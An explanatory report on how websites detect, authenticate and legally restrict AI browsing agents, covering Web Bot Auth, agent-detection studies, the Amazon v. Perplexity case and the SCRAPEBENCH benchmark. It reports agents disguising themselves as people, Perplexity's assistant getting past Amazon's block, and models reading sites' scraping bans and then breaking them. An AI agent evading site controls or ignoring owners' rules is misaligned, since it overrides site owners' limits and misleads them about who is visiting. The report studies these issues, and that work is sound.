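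Pattison and colleagues say these checks worked well against older bots, which often requested pages faster than a person could or left traces of a browser running without a screen. An agent in its user's own browser passes most of them because it has the user's internet address and a real browser's name and fingerprint. It may also be able to solve the CAPTCHA, so the site has to judge by how the visitor behaves.

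*FP-Agent* tested how well a website can identify AI agents by their behavior. The researchers built a site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made another 546. Browser fingerprints were of limited use when several agents shared the same one. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the students and from one another. A classifier trained on browser and behavioral data detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

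The comparison makes the researchers' classifier look better than it is, because they trained it on visits from the same seven agents they tested it on. A new agent, or a new version of an old one, might behave differently. The human visitors were all undergraduates at one university, and people who use a screen reader or can't use a mouse may look more like agents than those students did.

Even a small error rate matters when agents are rare. In an invented example, 100 of a newspaper's 10,000 visits come from agents, and a detector flags all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the human visits, or 99. About half of the flagged visits are then from people. The newspaper might accept that if it only shows flagged visitors a CAPTCHA, but probably not if it turns them away.

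### Honest agents that sites refuse

Commercial detection tools were built to determine whether a visitor is human. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) explains that sites still classify visitors as either human or bot when an agent doesn't declare itself, so they put a reader's assistant in the same class as a scraper.

Declaring itself may not help the agent either. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, researchers requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites under an ordinary Chrome name and then under other names, with everything else about the visitor unchanged. They counted a refusal only where the site had served Chrome:

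| Name in the user-agent string | Sites that refused it |
| --- | --- |
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21% |
| AI programs, lowest to highest | 18–28% |

A program with an unfamiliar name got into more sites than one named ChatGPT-User. Most of the refusals came from a few intermediaries that filter traffic for many sites. In 88% of the cases where an AI fetcher was refused, the site's robots.txt didn't include the refusal. Some owners may not know that their sites refuse these programs.

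These figures overstate how often sites refuse genuine fetchers, because the researchers only imitated ChatGPT-User. Their requests didn't come from an address that OpenAI publishes, so a site that checked addresses was right to refuse them. The researchers therefore had Anthropic's real fetcher request a sample of pages, and it received 77% of those that had refused their imitation. If the same share applied to every AI name in the table, roughly 4–6% of sites would refuse real fetchers.

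Checking IP addresses doesn't help a site verify an agent that runs on its user's computer. If the agent identified itself truthfully from a home connection, it would look the same as an impostor using its name.

### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth replaces the address check with a signature. The current draft, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, works as follows:

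1. The agent's operator creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. The public key can check those signatures but can't make new ones.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file that normally sits at a fixed address on its domain.
3. Before requesting a page, the agent chooses which parts of the request to sign. It adds the current time and an expiry time and produces a signature with the private key.
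4. The agent sends the request with three extra lines. One of them, Signature-Agent, says where to find its keys.
5. The site fetches the directory, finds the right key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory so that it needn't fetch it again for every request.

A signed request for the article on the tram line might look like this, with invented names and shortened codes:

```
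GET /news/tram-line HTTP/1.1
Host: newspaper.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796472000;expires=1796475600;
    keyid="ba3e64==";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:YWJj:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for a page. Signature-Agent tells the newspaper that it can get the key from assistant.example. Signature-Input lists what the agent signed, including the type of request (GET), the newspaper's domain, the path of the article and the Signature-Agent line itself. The two long numbers are times in seconds that make the signature valid for one hour. The "keyid" identifies which key in the directory to use, the tag marks the signature as Web Bot Auth, and the last line is the signature.

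An impostor can copy the Signature-Agent line but can't produce a matching signature without the private key. It could still copy a whole signed request and resend it, so the expiry time and the choice of signed parts matter. The draft requires an agent to sign only the site's domain and the Signature-Agent line, and a signature covering only those would work for any page on the site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. The request from ChatGPT's agent that Willison examined in 2025 had a signature that covered the domain, the type of request and the path, and expired after an hour.

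The draft doesn't require a signature to cover what an agent types into a form, though an agent can add a code that does. The draft also has no way to cancel a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but sites may keep accepting the key until their saved copies expire.

### A late standard

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page gives the working group's charter, which took effect in October 2025. The group was to send two standards for approval by April 2026, one on authenticating bots and one on conveying more information about them. An operational guide was due that August, and the group missed all three deadlines. The current draft, which the group adopted on September 1, 2026, expires on March 5, 2027, unless a new version replaces it.

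Disagreement about the work's purpose probably contributed to the delay. At a November 2025 meeting, several engineers asked the group to define the problem before choosing a solution (IETF, 2025). The chairs skipped the detailed proposals, and one chair acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. The July 2026 agenda allotted 40 minutes to the signing draft and 40 to a rival proposal that hides which agent is visiting (IETF, 2026).

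### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a certain address signed the request. If that address belongs to chatgpt.com, the newspaper can conclude that the request came from OpenAI's system. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't show whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. Someone running a scraper can buy a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly.

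The signature doesn't identify the person behind the agent either. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning OpenAI's users can control what it does. The signature also doesn't prove that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity.

A missing signature proves even less, since almost none of the browsers people use send one. Meunier and Major write that their draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned visitors differently, but sites are free to do so.

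| What the newspaper may want to know | Does a valid signature tell it? | Proposal that might |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which company's system sent this? | Yes, if it recognizes the address | – |
| What is the agent for, and does it follow robots.txt? | No | Agent cards and registries |
| Which customer of a platform is running it? | No | Cloudflare's forwarded-operator header |
| Is it acting for one of our subscribers? | No | Delegation credentials |
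| May it come in? | No | The newspaper's own decision |

### Cards, forwarded names and delegation

An agent card is a public file in which an operator describes its agent. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, give a sample, shortened here:

```
{
  "client_name": "Example Bot",
  "contacts": ["mailto:bot-support@example.com"],
  "web_bot_auth": {
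    "rfc9309-compliance": ["User-Agent", "Allow", "Disallow"],
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=10rps;max=100rps"
  }
}
```

The card gives a contact address, the parts of robots.txt that the agent implements, and an estimated average rate of ten requests per second. Anyone can publish a registry, which is a list of links to such cards. A small newspaper could adopt a registry kept by a trade association instead of judging every agent itself.

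The operator writes its own card, so someone still has to check the card's promises. The "trigger" field allows only "fetcher", for requests a user initiates, and "crawler", for autonomous scanning. So an assistant that chooses which pages to visit could plausibly call itself a fetcher.

Cloudflare's proposal addresses platforms that run agents for thousands of other businesses. A site may trust the platform without trusting everyone who uses it. Lee and Becker propose that the platform pass along the operator's name in an existing line called Forwarded, with an optional statement of how the operator will use the page:

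```
Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"
```

A site that allows OpenAI could then recognize it when it uses another company's platform. The site has to trust the platform to give the right name, though a platform that lied could lose its trusted status with Cloudflare.

Delegation credentials would let an agent use rights its user already has. Bandara and colleagues suggest that the agent send a token that links it to its user's account without revealing who the user is. A subscriber's agent could then read the article on the tram line without the subscriber's password. But if the newspaper issued the token when the subscriber logged in, it could probably work out who the subscriber was.

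Web Bot Auth deliberately leaves delegation to later work. In an example from the draft, Alice's agent uses a browser hosted by another company, and the agent and browser both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser company passed on a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it, let alone that Alice wanted the page. A separate proposal, which Pauly (2026) put to the IETF's main web-protocol group in February, would let signers use either pseudonymous keys or delegation tokens.

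### Who signs and who checks

Companies began using signatures before the IETF had finished the standard:

| Agent | What it signs |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser | Its requests to websites |
| Google-Agent | Some requests, as an experiment |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser, which developers use to run their own agents | Requests, in a preview announced in October 2025 |

OpenAI says that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN Security and Vercel check its signatures automatically. Sites hosted on Vercel let the browser in without further setup, while OpenAI gives instructions for allowing it to customers of the other three. Akamai also names Amazon's AgentCore as a partner in its work on signed agents. A site that uses none of these services can write its own software to check signatures, but a regional newspaper is unlikely to do so.

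Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings as well as signatures, because Google doesn't yet sign every request. A site that blocked unsigned requests labelled Google-Agent would therefore block some that really came from Google.

Amazon's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* (2025) presents signing as a way to spare agents the challenges that detection systems show to unknown programs. Signing probably appeals to developers mainly for this reason. All three agents in the table run on company machines, where the operator can guard its private key. If a vendor put the same key into software on every user's computer, somebody could extract it. The vendor could sign each request on its own servers instead, but it would then be able to see which pages the user's agent was opening.

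### Why an agent would identify itself

Sites can more easily block an agent that identifies itself. If the agent also proves its identity, it can get into many of the sites that refuse an impostor, but still fewer sites than if it looked like a person. xAI's fetcher doesn't identify itself, so it presumably meets few of these refusals.

Lee and Becker reply that honesty should earn an agent more access. Cloudflare requires operators seeking Verified status to represent themselves honestly and not abuse the access it brings. It blocks unverified bots by default. But since July 2026, Verified status has only made a bot eligible for admission, and the site's settings for that bot's category decide whether it gets in.

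Signing therefore makes sense for a developer mainly where a site offers signed agents something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs, a higher request limit or permission to use the checkout. The threat of losing Verified status affects only companies that have it. For a developer whose agent passes as a person, the main risk is that sites get better at detecting it.

Some legitimate programs also have a good reason not to identify themselves. At the November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a Consumer Reports bot that checks what price a shop shows an anonymous customer. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price. Another participant, Samuel Schlesinger, found the example very compelling and said that helping sites block Consumer Reports would be a bad outcome.

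Web Bot Auth is voluntary, so such a bot could simply not sign its requests. The working group's charter also rules out work on telling non-participating bots from people. But if most legitimate agents start signing, sites may become more suspicious of unsigned visitors that look automated, and the bot may have trouble getting access.

### Gatekeepers and small developers

Most refusals of AI programs already come from a few intermediaries, and critics fear that signatures will give those intermediaries more control. The IETF working group's early *DRAFT Charter* said that the design should not create new "choke points" around the identity of non-browser programs. The approved charter calls only for "care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

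The protocol itself needs no central authority. An agent and a site need no prior relationship, and anyone with a domain can publish a key. Developers without a suitable server might use a directory hosted by someone else, an arrangement that a July 2026 draft at the IETF examines. With a signature, a developer also doesn't need to buy its own internet addresses, a process Meunier and Major describe as expensive and slow.

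Reputation is harder to get. A new developer can sign every request correctly and still be unknown to every site, whereas a site's staff will recognize chatgpt.com at once. Mark Nottingham, who had set out the original case for the work, acknowledged at the November meeting that reputations built over time could concentrate the market for bots. Alissa Cooper argued that commercial companies would be fine and that the group should focus on independent good actors with few resources. Gillmor thought that Web Bot Auth might become a fast lane for well-resourced providers. John Levine compared the problem to email, where reputation systems have had three decades to develop and still aren't perfect.

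The companies writing the standard also have an interest in it. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which checks signatures for many sites, and Major works at Google, which runs an agent that signs its requests. Their interest is a reason to want other companies, and sites themselves, to be able to check signatures and keep registries. It doesn't make the design bad, and the people who run such systems know the problem well.

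Signing also creates a privacy problem for people who run their own agents. A large company's signature covers requests for many users and identifies none of them. If one person signs with a personal key, every site that receives the signature can recognize that person's agent, and sites can compare their records. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to a person, and say that their protocol shouldn't be used for an agent that is meant to stay unidentified.

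### Proof without a name

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose an alternative for such agents. At the November meeting Rescorla had argued that sites should protect themselves from heavy traffic, not discriminate between particular bots, and that anonymous browsing was worth preserving. Their system would work roughly like this:

1. An agent registers with an "anchor", an organization that checks whether it meets a published policy. The policy might require a registered company or a $100 payment.
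2. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement.
3. On its first visit to the newspaper, the agent proves that it holds a valid endorsement without showing the endorsement itself. This uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The newspaper learns which anchor approved the agent, and that the agent hasn't already used the endorsement there in the current period.
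4. The newspaper gives the agent a credential for a limited number of requests, say 200. When the agent has used them up, the newspaper can refuse it until the next period.

The newspaper can limit each agent separately without knowing who runs it, and the authentication doesn't let the newspaper connect one visit with another. This is a form of the private rate limiting that Lee and Becker suggest exploring because "small sources of traffic need privacy".

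Anonymity also takes away controls that publishers want. The newspaper couldn't admit Claude and refuse ChatGPT if the same anchor had approved both, and it couldn't use the system to check which of them follows robots.txt. Its address checks would still work, but they might reveal who was visiting. An operator could collect several credentials if registration were easy. Stricter requirements would prevent that, but requiring a $100 fee or a registered company would exclude some of the people the system is meant to help.

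The anchors could become gatekeepers too. Rescorla and Barnes want agents to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are only a few anchors. They say a company serving many websites might act as an anchor. Such a company could refuse to endorse an agent, but it couldn't learn which sites an endorsed agent visited just by matching credentials. The draft is at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes say it hasn't yet had significant security analysis.

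Rescorla and Barnes say that a site could also use the system to admit only agents that take part in a payment scheme, without learning which agent was visiting. For example, an anchor might endorse only agents whose operators had agreed to pay.

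## Whether site terms bind a user's agent in law

A site that can't recognize or block an agent may try to sue the company that makes it. In the United States, the site can sue under laws on computer access, contract, trespass and copyright. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that when an agent works in a browser on its user's own computer, it is the user who accesses the site under the main anti-hacking law. Site terms may still bind the user, who has often accepted them, but they are harder to enforce against the agent's maker, which may never have accepted them.

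### Amazon's complaint and the injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what followed. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet's assistant out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and sued in November.

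Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon's suit accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. In a passage that Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon argued that agents inside password-protected accounts put customers at risk, and that its Conditions of Use require such agents to identify themselves.

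But Amazon didn't sue for breach of those conditions at first. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and on a similar California statute. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer;
2. it did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had;
3. it thereby obtained information from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer on the internet;
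4. the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

On the second point, Amazon had a helpful precedent in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). Users had given their Facebook logins to a company that combined several social networks in one place. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, let Facebook revoke the company's access despite the users' consent. After Facebook sent a letter telling the company to stop, further access was unauthorized.

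Judge Maxine Chesney reasoned similarly on March 9, 2026, when she granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the case is decided. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she found that Amazon hadn't authorized Perplexity's access and that permission from Amazon's customers didn't change this. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that she thought the question was close. The injunction apparently never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it first, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

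### Why the court held that the user does the accessing

On August 4, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges canceled the injunction. Their opinion addresses the first item on the list, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. They relied on the technical account in EFF's brief, which they said "articulates the nature of the system most clearly". According to the brief, only the customer's browser contacts Amazon, while Perplexity's servers guide the assistant based on screenshots.

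From those facts the court reasoned as follows:

1. To access a computer is to enter it, or a particular part of it. The definition comes from Van Buren v. United States (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law by misusing information they are entitled to open.
2. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word means a person or a company. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't be the one doing the accessing.
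3. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions doesn't, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's computers.
4. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

The judges supported this with the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. The CFAA carries criminal as well as civil penalties, and the judges feared that Amazon's reading could make customers criminals merely for using Comet. Amazon's claim under the California statute failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). But the judges still asked who had caused the access, and concluded that the customer had.

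The third step is the most open to dispute. Perplexity's servers determine what the assistant does next, and the customer may have typed only one sentence. Amazon argued that a company giving such detailed directions takes part in what the assistant does. The argument seems stronger under the California law, since a company that sends the instruction to press a button has at least helped to cause the press. The court answered that the assistant also depends on the customer's direction. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing the site.

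The opinion doesn't specify how much control would be too much. Commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the line "undefined and currently invisible". He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software and RMG assisted them, much as Perplexity assists Comet's users. Ticketmaster won on several other legal theories, so Amazon could still win.

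The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant made shopping worse, for instance by missing the best price. According to SCC Online, the court answered that customers would blame the assistant, since they had chosen to use it. Amazon's evidence of a security risk was also limited.

### What Amazon did next

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. Amazon argued that the panel had failed to defer to Judge Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). A software trade group supported Amazon, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). On September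 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest request and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, because the ruling depends on Perplexity's servers never contacting the store. The appeals court had considered only an early set of facts, and the trial court may find different ones.

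Amazon also relied on its terms when it blocked Muse in the same week. The message that customers saw cited the Conditions of Use they had accepted, so Amazon was invoking its contract with them, not one with Meta.

### Agents that run on the vendor's servers

Many agents, unlike Comet, contact sites from the vendor's own computers. Examples include OpenAI's hosted browser, Google-Agent and fetchers such as ChatGPT-User. The law firms Cooley and Wilson Sonsini both expect such products to carry more risk, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers not to connect their own systems directly to other companies' sites.

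Direct contact isn't enough for liability, however, because the access must also be unauthorized. In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that copying data from public web pages isn't access "without authorization", as the law firm Ropes & Gray summarizes it. The risk therefore depends on both the page and the machine:

| Where the agent runs | Page open to everyone | Page behind a login |
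| --- | --- | --- |
| User's computer | Little risk for the vendor | Little risk if the agent works like Comet |
| Vendor's servers | Little risk, because of hiQ | The vendor may be liable if the site has told it to stop, as in Power Ventures |

In the Ninth Circuit, ChatGPT-User probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law, by opening a regional newspaper's free article, even if robots.txt forbids it. A hosted browser that logs in to a bank after the bank has refused it access is in a much weaker legal position. These are predictions, and courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions.

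### Who has agreed to the terms

A site's terms are enforceable only against someone who has agreed to them. In Berman v. Freedom Financial Network (2022), the Ninth Circuit required a conspicuous notice of the terms and an action that clearly shows agreement, such as ticking a box, unless the visitor actually knew of the terms. It had already held in Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014) that a link at the foot of the page doesn't bind a visitor who doesn't know of the terms. So an Amazon customer probably made a contract by opening an account, while someone who reads the free tram article probably hasn't made one.

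A user who has agreed to terms that forbid agents breaches them by sending one. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through terms for its users. A user can't avoid this by letting the agent click "I agree", because nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a person can make a contract through an automated program even without looking at what the program accepted.

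The agent's maker is harder to hold to the terms. A site could rely on Register.com v. Verio (2004), in which a New York appeals court held that a company had accepted a database's conditions by using it daily while knowing those conditions. Perplexity knew Amazon's position. But if the customer is the one visiting Amazon, it is hard to argue that Perplexity accepted the terms by visiting. The reasoning in Register.com fits a hosted browser or a fetcher better.

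Amazon could instead accuse Perplexity of tortious interference, which means knowingly causing other people to break their contracts. Wilson Sonsini lists this among the claims the appeals court didn't decide. The claim suits Amazon's situation because Perplexity need only have known about the customers' agreement and disrupted it, even if Perplexity never agreed to anything itself. Amazon would still have to prove that the disruption caused it a loss.

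Companies have won breach-of-contract claims after losing on computer-access claims. After hiQ won in the appeals court, the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

The terms must also cover what the program did. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms didn't forbid a company with Facebook and Instagram accounts from scraping public pages while logged out. In a case X brought, another judge there went further the same year and held that federal copyright law prevented X from using its terms to control the copying of its users' public posts. Both cases were about bulk scraping, but they suggest that a newspaper's subscriber agreement would do little to stop an agent from reading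 the paper's free pages without logging in.

Few shops will want to sue their own customers over an agent, and most would rather close an account. Goldman still worries that if courts enforce such terms strictly, people could become liable by accident unless they check the terms of every service they use. But a site that has plainly refused agents gets no help from the law if courts don't. He sees no easy answer, because sites need some legal protection against attacks but tend to claim more than they need.

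### Trespass depends on the load

Site owners have also sued for trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's movable property, in these cases servers. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), a federal court in California ordered an auction-search company to stop crawling eBay, which it had been doing about 100,000 times a day. The crawling made up less than 2% of eBay's traffic, but the judge feared that others would do the same if he allowed it.

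Three years later, California's highest court made such claims harder to win in Intel v. Hamidi (2003). A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and the court held that this wasn't trespass because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. A single visit from a reader's agent doesn't impair a server either. If one vendor's fetchers slowed the newspaper's site with too many requests, the newspaper would have a reasonable claim, and it wouldn't need to prove that anyone had agreed to its terms.

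### Robots.txt, paywalls and circumvention

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) separately forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. A measure qualifies if, in its normal operation, it requires a person to use information, a process or a treatment that the copyright owner has authorized, such as a password, to reach the work.

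Robots.txt doesn't seem to count as an access control. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of circumvention for collecting pages that its robots.txt files disallowed. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, dismissed that claim and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The case was about training crawlers, but the reasoning also applies to fetchers, which can ignore the file just as easily. The answer may change if a server enforces the file. In a 2007 case in Pennsylvania, a judge treated robots.txt as an access control because the Internet Archive's system read the file and withheld old copies of the pages it listed.

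A CAPTCHA is more likely to count as an access control, and in the RMG case the judge found that Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA probably was one. Reddit made a related argument in October 2025, when it sued Perplexity and three scraping companies for allegedly getting past Google's defenses against bots to copy Reddit posts from search results. One difficulty with such claims is that a bot filter may exist to protect a server from traffic rather than a copyrighted work from copying.

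Downloading content may lead to a legal claim even if the content is free to view. In Cordova v. Huneault, a magistrate judge in California decided in early 2026 that a claim over downloaded YouTube clips could go ahead. Anyone could watch the videos, but YouTube scrambles part of each video file's address to prevent downloading.

An agent that broke through a server-side paywall would clearly be circumventing it, but an agent that logs in with its own user's password may not be. In I.M.S. v. Berkshire (2004), a New York court held that using a valid password without permission isn't circumvention, because the access control still works as intended. Some later courts have disagreed. A subscriber's agent has a stronger case than the defendant in Berkshire, which had used someone else's password.

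A client-side paywall is the hardest to classify. The publisher could argue that the script covering the article is the access control and that a program bypasses it by reading the text underneath. The agent's maker could reply that the server had already delivered the whole article without requiring anything. The statute's wording favors the maker, particularly if the agent's fetcher never runs scripts on any site. A product that deliberately removed the cover would be harder to defend.

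Publishers can bring ordinary copyright claims whether or not their DMCA claims succeed. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so an assistant may say what the tram line will cost. But the agents that gave Columbia Journalism Review's reporters a whole magazine article reproduced its protected wording. Their makers would probably need to show fair use, which American courts judge case by case.

### The European rules on reservations

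European law gives machine-readable refusals more force than US law does, at least against text and data mining, the automated analysis of text or data to generate information. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for this purpose, including for profit, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For material on the open web, the directive says the reservation should be machine-readable. A company that mines a page despite a valid reservation is not covered by this exception and may be infringing copyright. In the United States, ignoring a refusal in robots.txt does not by itself break any copyright rule.

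Courts have disagreed about what makes a reservation of rights valid. A German photographer cited a stock-photo site's terms, written in ordinary English, in objecting to the use of one of his pictures in an AI dataset. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that a machine might be able to read such terms. The regional appeal court ruled against him in December 2025, partly because he hadn't shown that programs could do so in 2021, when the picture was copied. An Amsterdam court found in 2024 that a publisher had not validly reserved its rights against a news-monitoring service, because the publisher's robots.txt named only certain AI bots. This ruling gives publishers a legal reason to use an allowlist.

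The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The rules behind that duty were written mainly with training in mind, and it is less certain how they apply to an agent that opens one page. Summarizing the page may count as mining, since the definition is broad. The vendor could instead rely on an older exception for temporary copies, which the EU's highest court applied in 2014 to the copies a browser makes when a person views a page. The exception would suit an agent that deletes the article after answering, but not a service that keeps the copy and uses it to answer other people.

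In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a site whose database has no special legal protection may still restrict use of that database by contract. As in the United States, the visitor must have agreed to the contract.

### Where the law and a good norm differ

None of these laws was written to decide what an agent owes a publisher. Under the CFAA ruling, liability can depend on whether the request came from a laptop or a data center, although the newspaper loses a reader either way. Under contract law, the outcome depends on whether someone ticked a box. Anti-circumvention law gives more protection to a publisher that requires a password than to one that only makes a request, even if both have made their wishes equally clear.

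An agent can therefore do something lawful that is still hard to justify. A fetcher can probably ignore robots.txt on a free page without breaking American access law, but the owner's request is still a reason to stay away. Conversely, a customer who has trouble using a mouse might breach a shop's terms by having an agent place an order, even if she supervises the agent and it declares its identity. She would have a moral case for delegating, but it wouldn't be a defense to a contract claim.

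The ruling also gives developers an incentive to run agents in the user's own browser, where sites have more trouble detecting them. This design exposes the vendor to less legal risk inside users' accounts than running the agent on the vendor's machines, and the court did not require developers to announce the agent.

Congress could change this. Ropes & Gray sees growing federal and state interest in new legislation on agents. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act dates from June 2026, two months before the Ninth Circuit ruled. Until a law settles the matter, a developer whose lawyers approve an agent's access to a site still has to decide whether the agent should use the site.

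## What developers build into agents and which defaults they could choose

When someone asks an AI model to fetch a web page, the model usually ignores the site's rules unless the request includes the text of those rules. Developers can change this through the model's training, the instructions they give it or the software that fetches pages. But an agent that is simply more cautious also refuses to open more of the pages it is allowed to open.

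### How often models follow a site's rules

*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six models by having each one scrape the landing pages of 1,895 popular English-language websites, which means collecting the pages' content automatically. The researchers had first used GPT-5.2 to label the sites, 1,626 as explicitly prohibiting scraping and 269 as not prohibiting it. A hand check of 15% of the sites agreed with about 98% of its labels.

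The model had one tool, which it could use up to five times per site to fetch any page, including robots.txt and the site terms. Fetching ordinary content from a site that prohibited it counted as a violation, and fetching none from a site that allowed it counted as an over-refusal.

The researchers worded the request in eight ways. These are the shares of prohibiting sites that each model left alone under four of them:

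| Request | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.2 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3 Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Scrape the landing page", nothing more | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 11% | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| With links to the site's rules | 41.5% | 16.6% | 14.2% | 7.9% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| With the rules pasted in and a legal warning | 85.9% | 85.7% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 13.8% |
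| With an instruction to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 41.6% | 11.7% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 1.7% |

Pasting in the rules without a warning brought Claude to 83.6%, Gemini to 75.2% and GPT to 73.9%. GPT did worse when the researchers added the warning. The figures for Kimi and Grok are less trustworthy. Eight prompts on 1,895 sites would take at least 15,160 requests per model, but the paper lists only 3,464 for Kimi and 5,340 for Grok.

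Models often opened a site's rules and then violated them. When given the links, GPT opened robots.txt every time and the page linked as the site's terms 82.8% of the time, but it complied on only 14.2% of sites. The researchers examined 1,260 violations, and the model's output included a reason in 535 of them. About 70% of those reasons were that robots.txt allowed the visit, which ignored the terms, and another 18.5% misread the terms.

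Bad links may explain part of this. In three of the four sample runs that Imperial and colleagues print, the link meant for the site's terms led elsewhere. Microsoft's link went to a page about recycling, the National Institutes of Health's went to one about congressional hearings, and Budget's redirected to a privacy notice.

Of the 1,626 sites that prohibit scraping, 1,024 do so in their terms but not in robots.txt. An agent that obeyed robots.txt but didn't read the terms would therefore break the rules of 63% of these sites, by the benchmark's count.

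### Whether opening one page is scraping

That count depends on a broad definition of a scraping ban. The labeling instructions included bans on copying or reproducing content, because scraping involves copying. But every browser copies a page to display it, and a clause against reproducing a site's articles is usually meant to stop people from republishing them.

The robots.txt labels are also broad, because the benchmark counted a site as prohibiting scraping if its file blocked any named AI crawler, such as ClaudeBot. The benchmark's own fetcher used the name AcademicResearchBot. If a model found only a rule for ClaudeBot and opened the page, it would have followed the robots.txt standard, but the benchmark would still have recorded a violation.

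Some bans clearly cover even a single page. A notice in Adobe's robots.txt file, for example, forbids using "robots or other automated means" to access the site without permission. But a shop that bans "scraping" may only want to stop competitors from harvesting its prices, and an agent that visits its front page once for one customer doesn't cause that harm. The benchmark doesn't distinguish between these kinds of clause.

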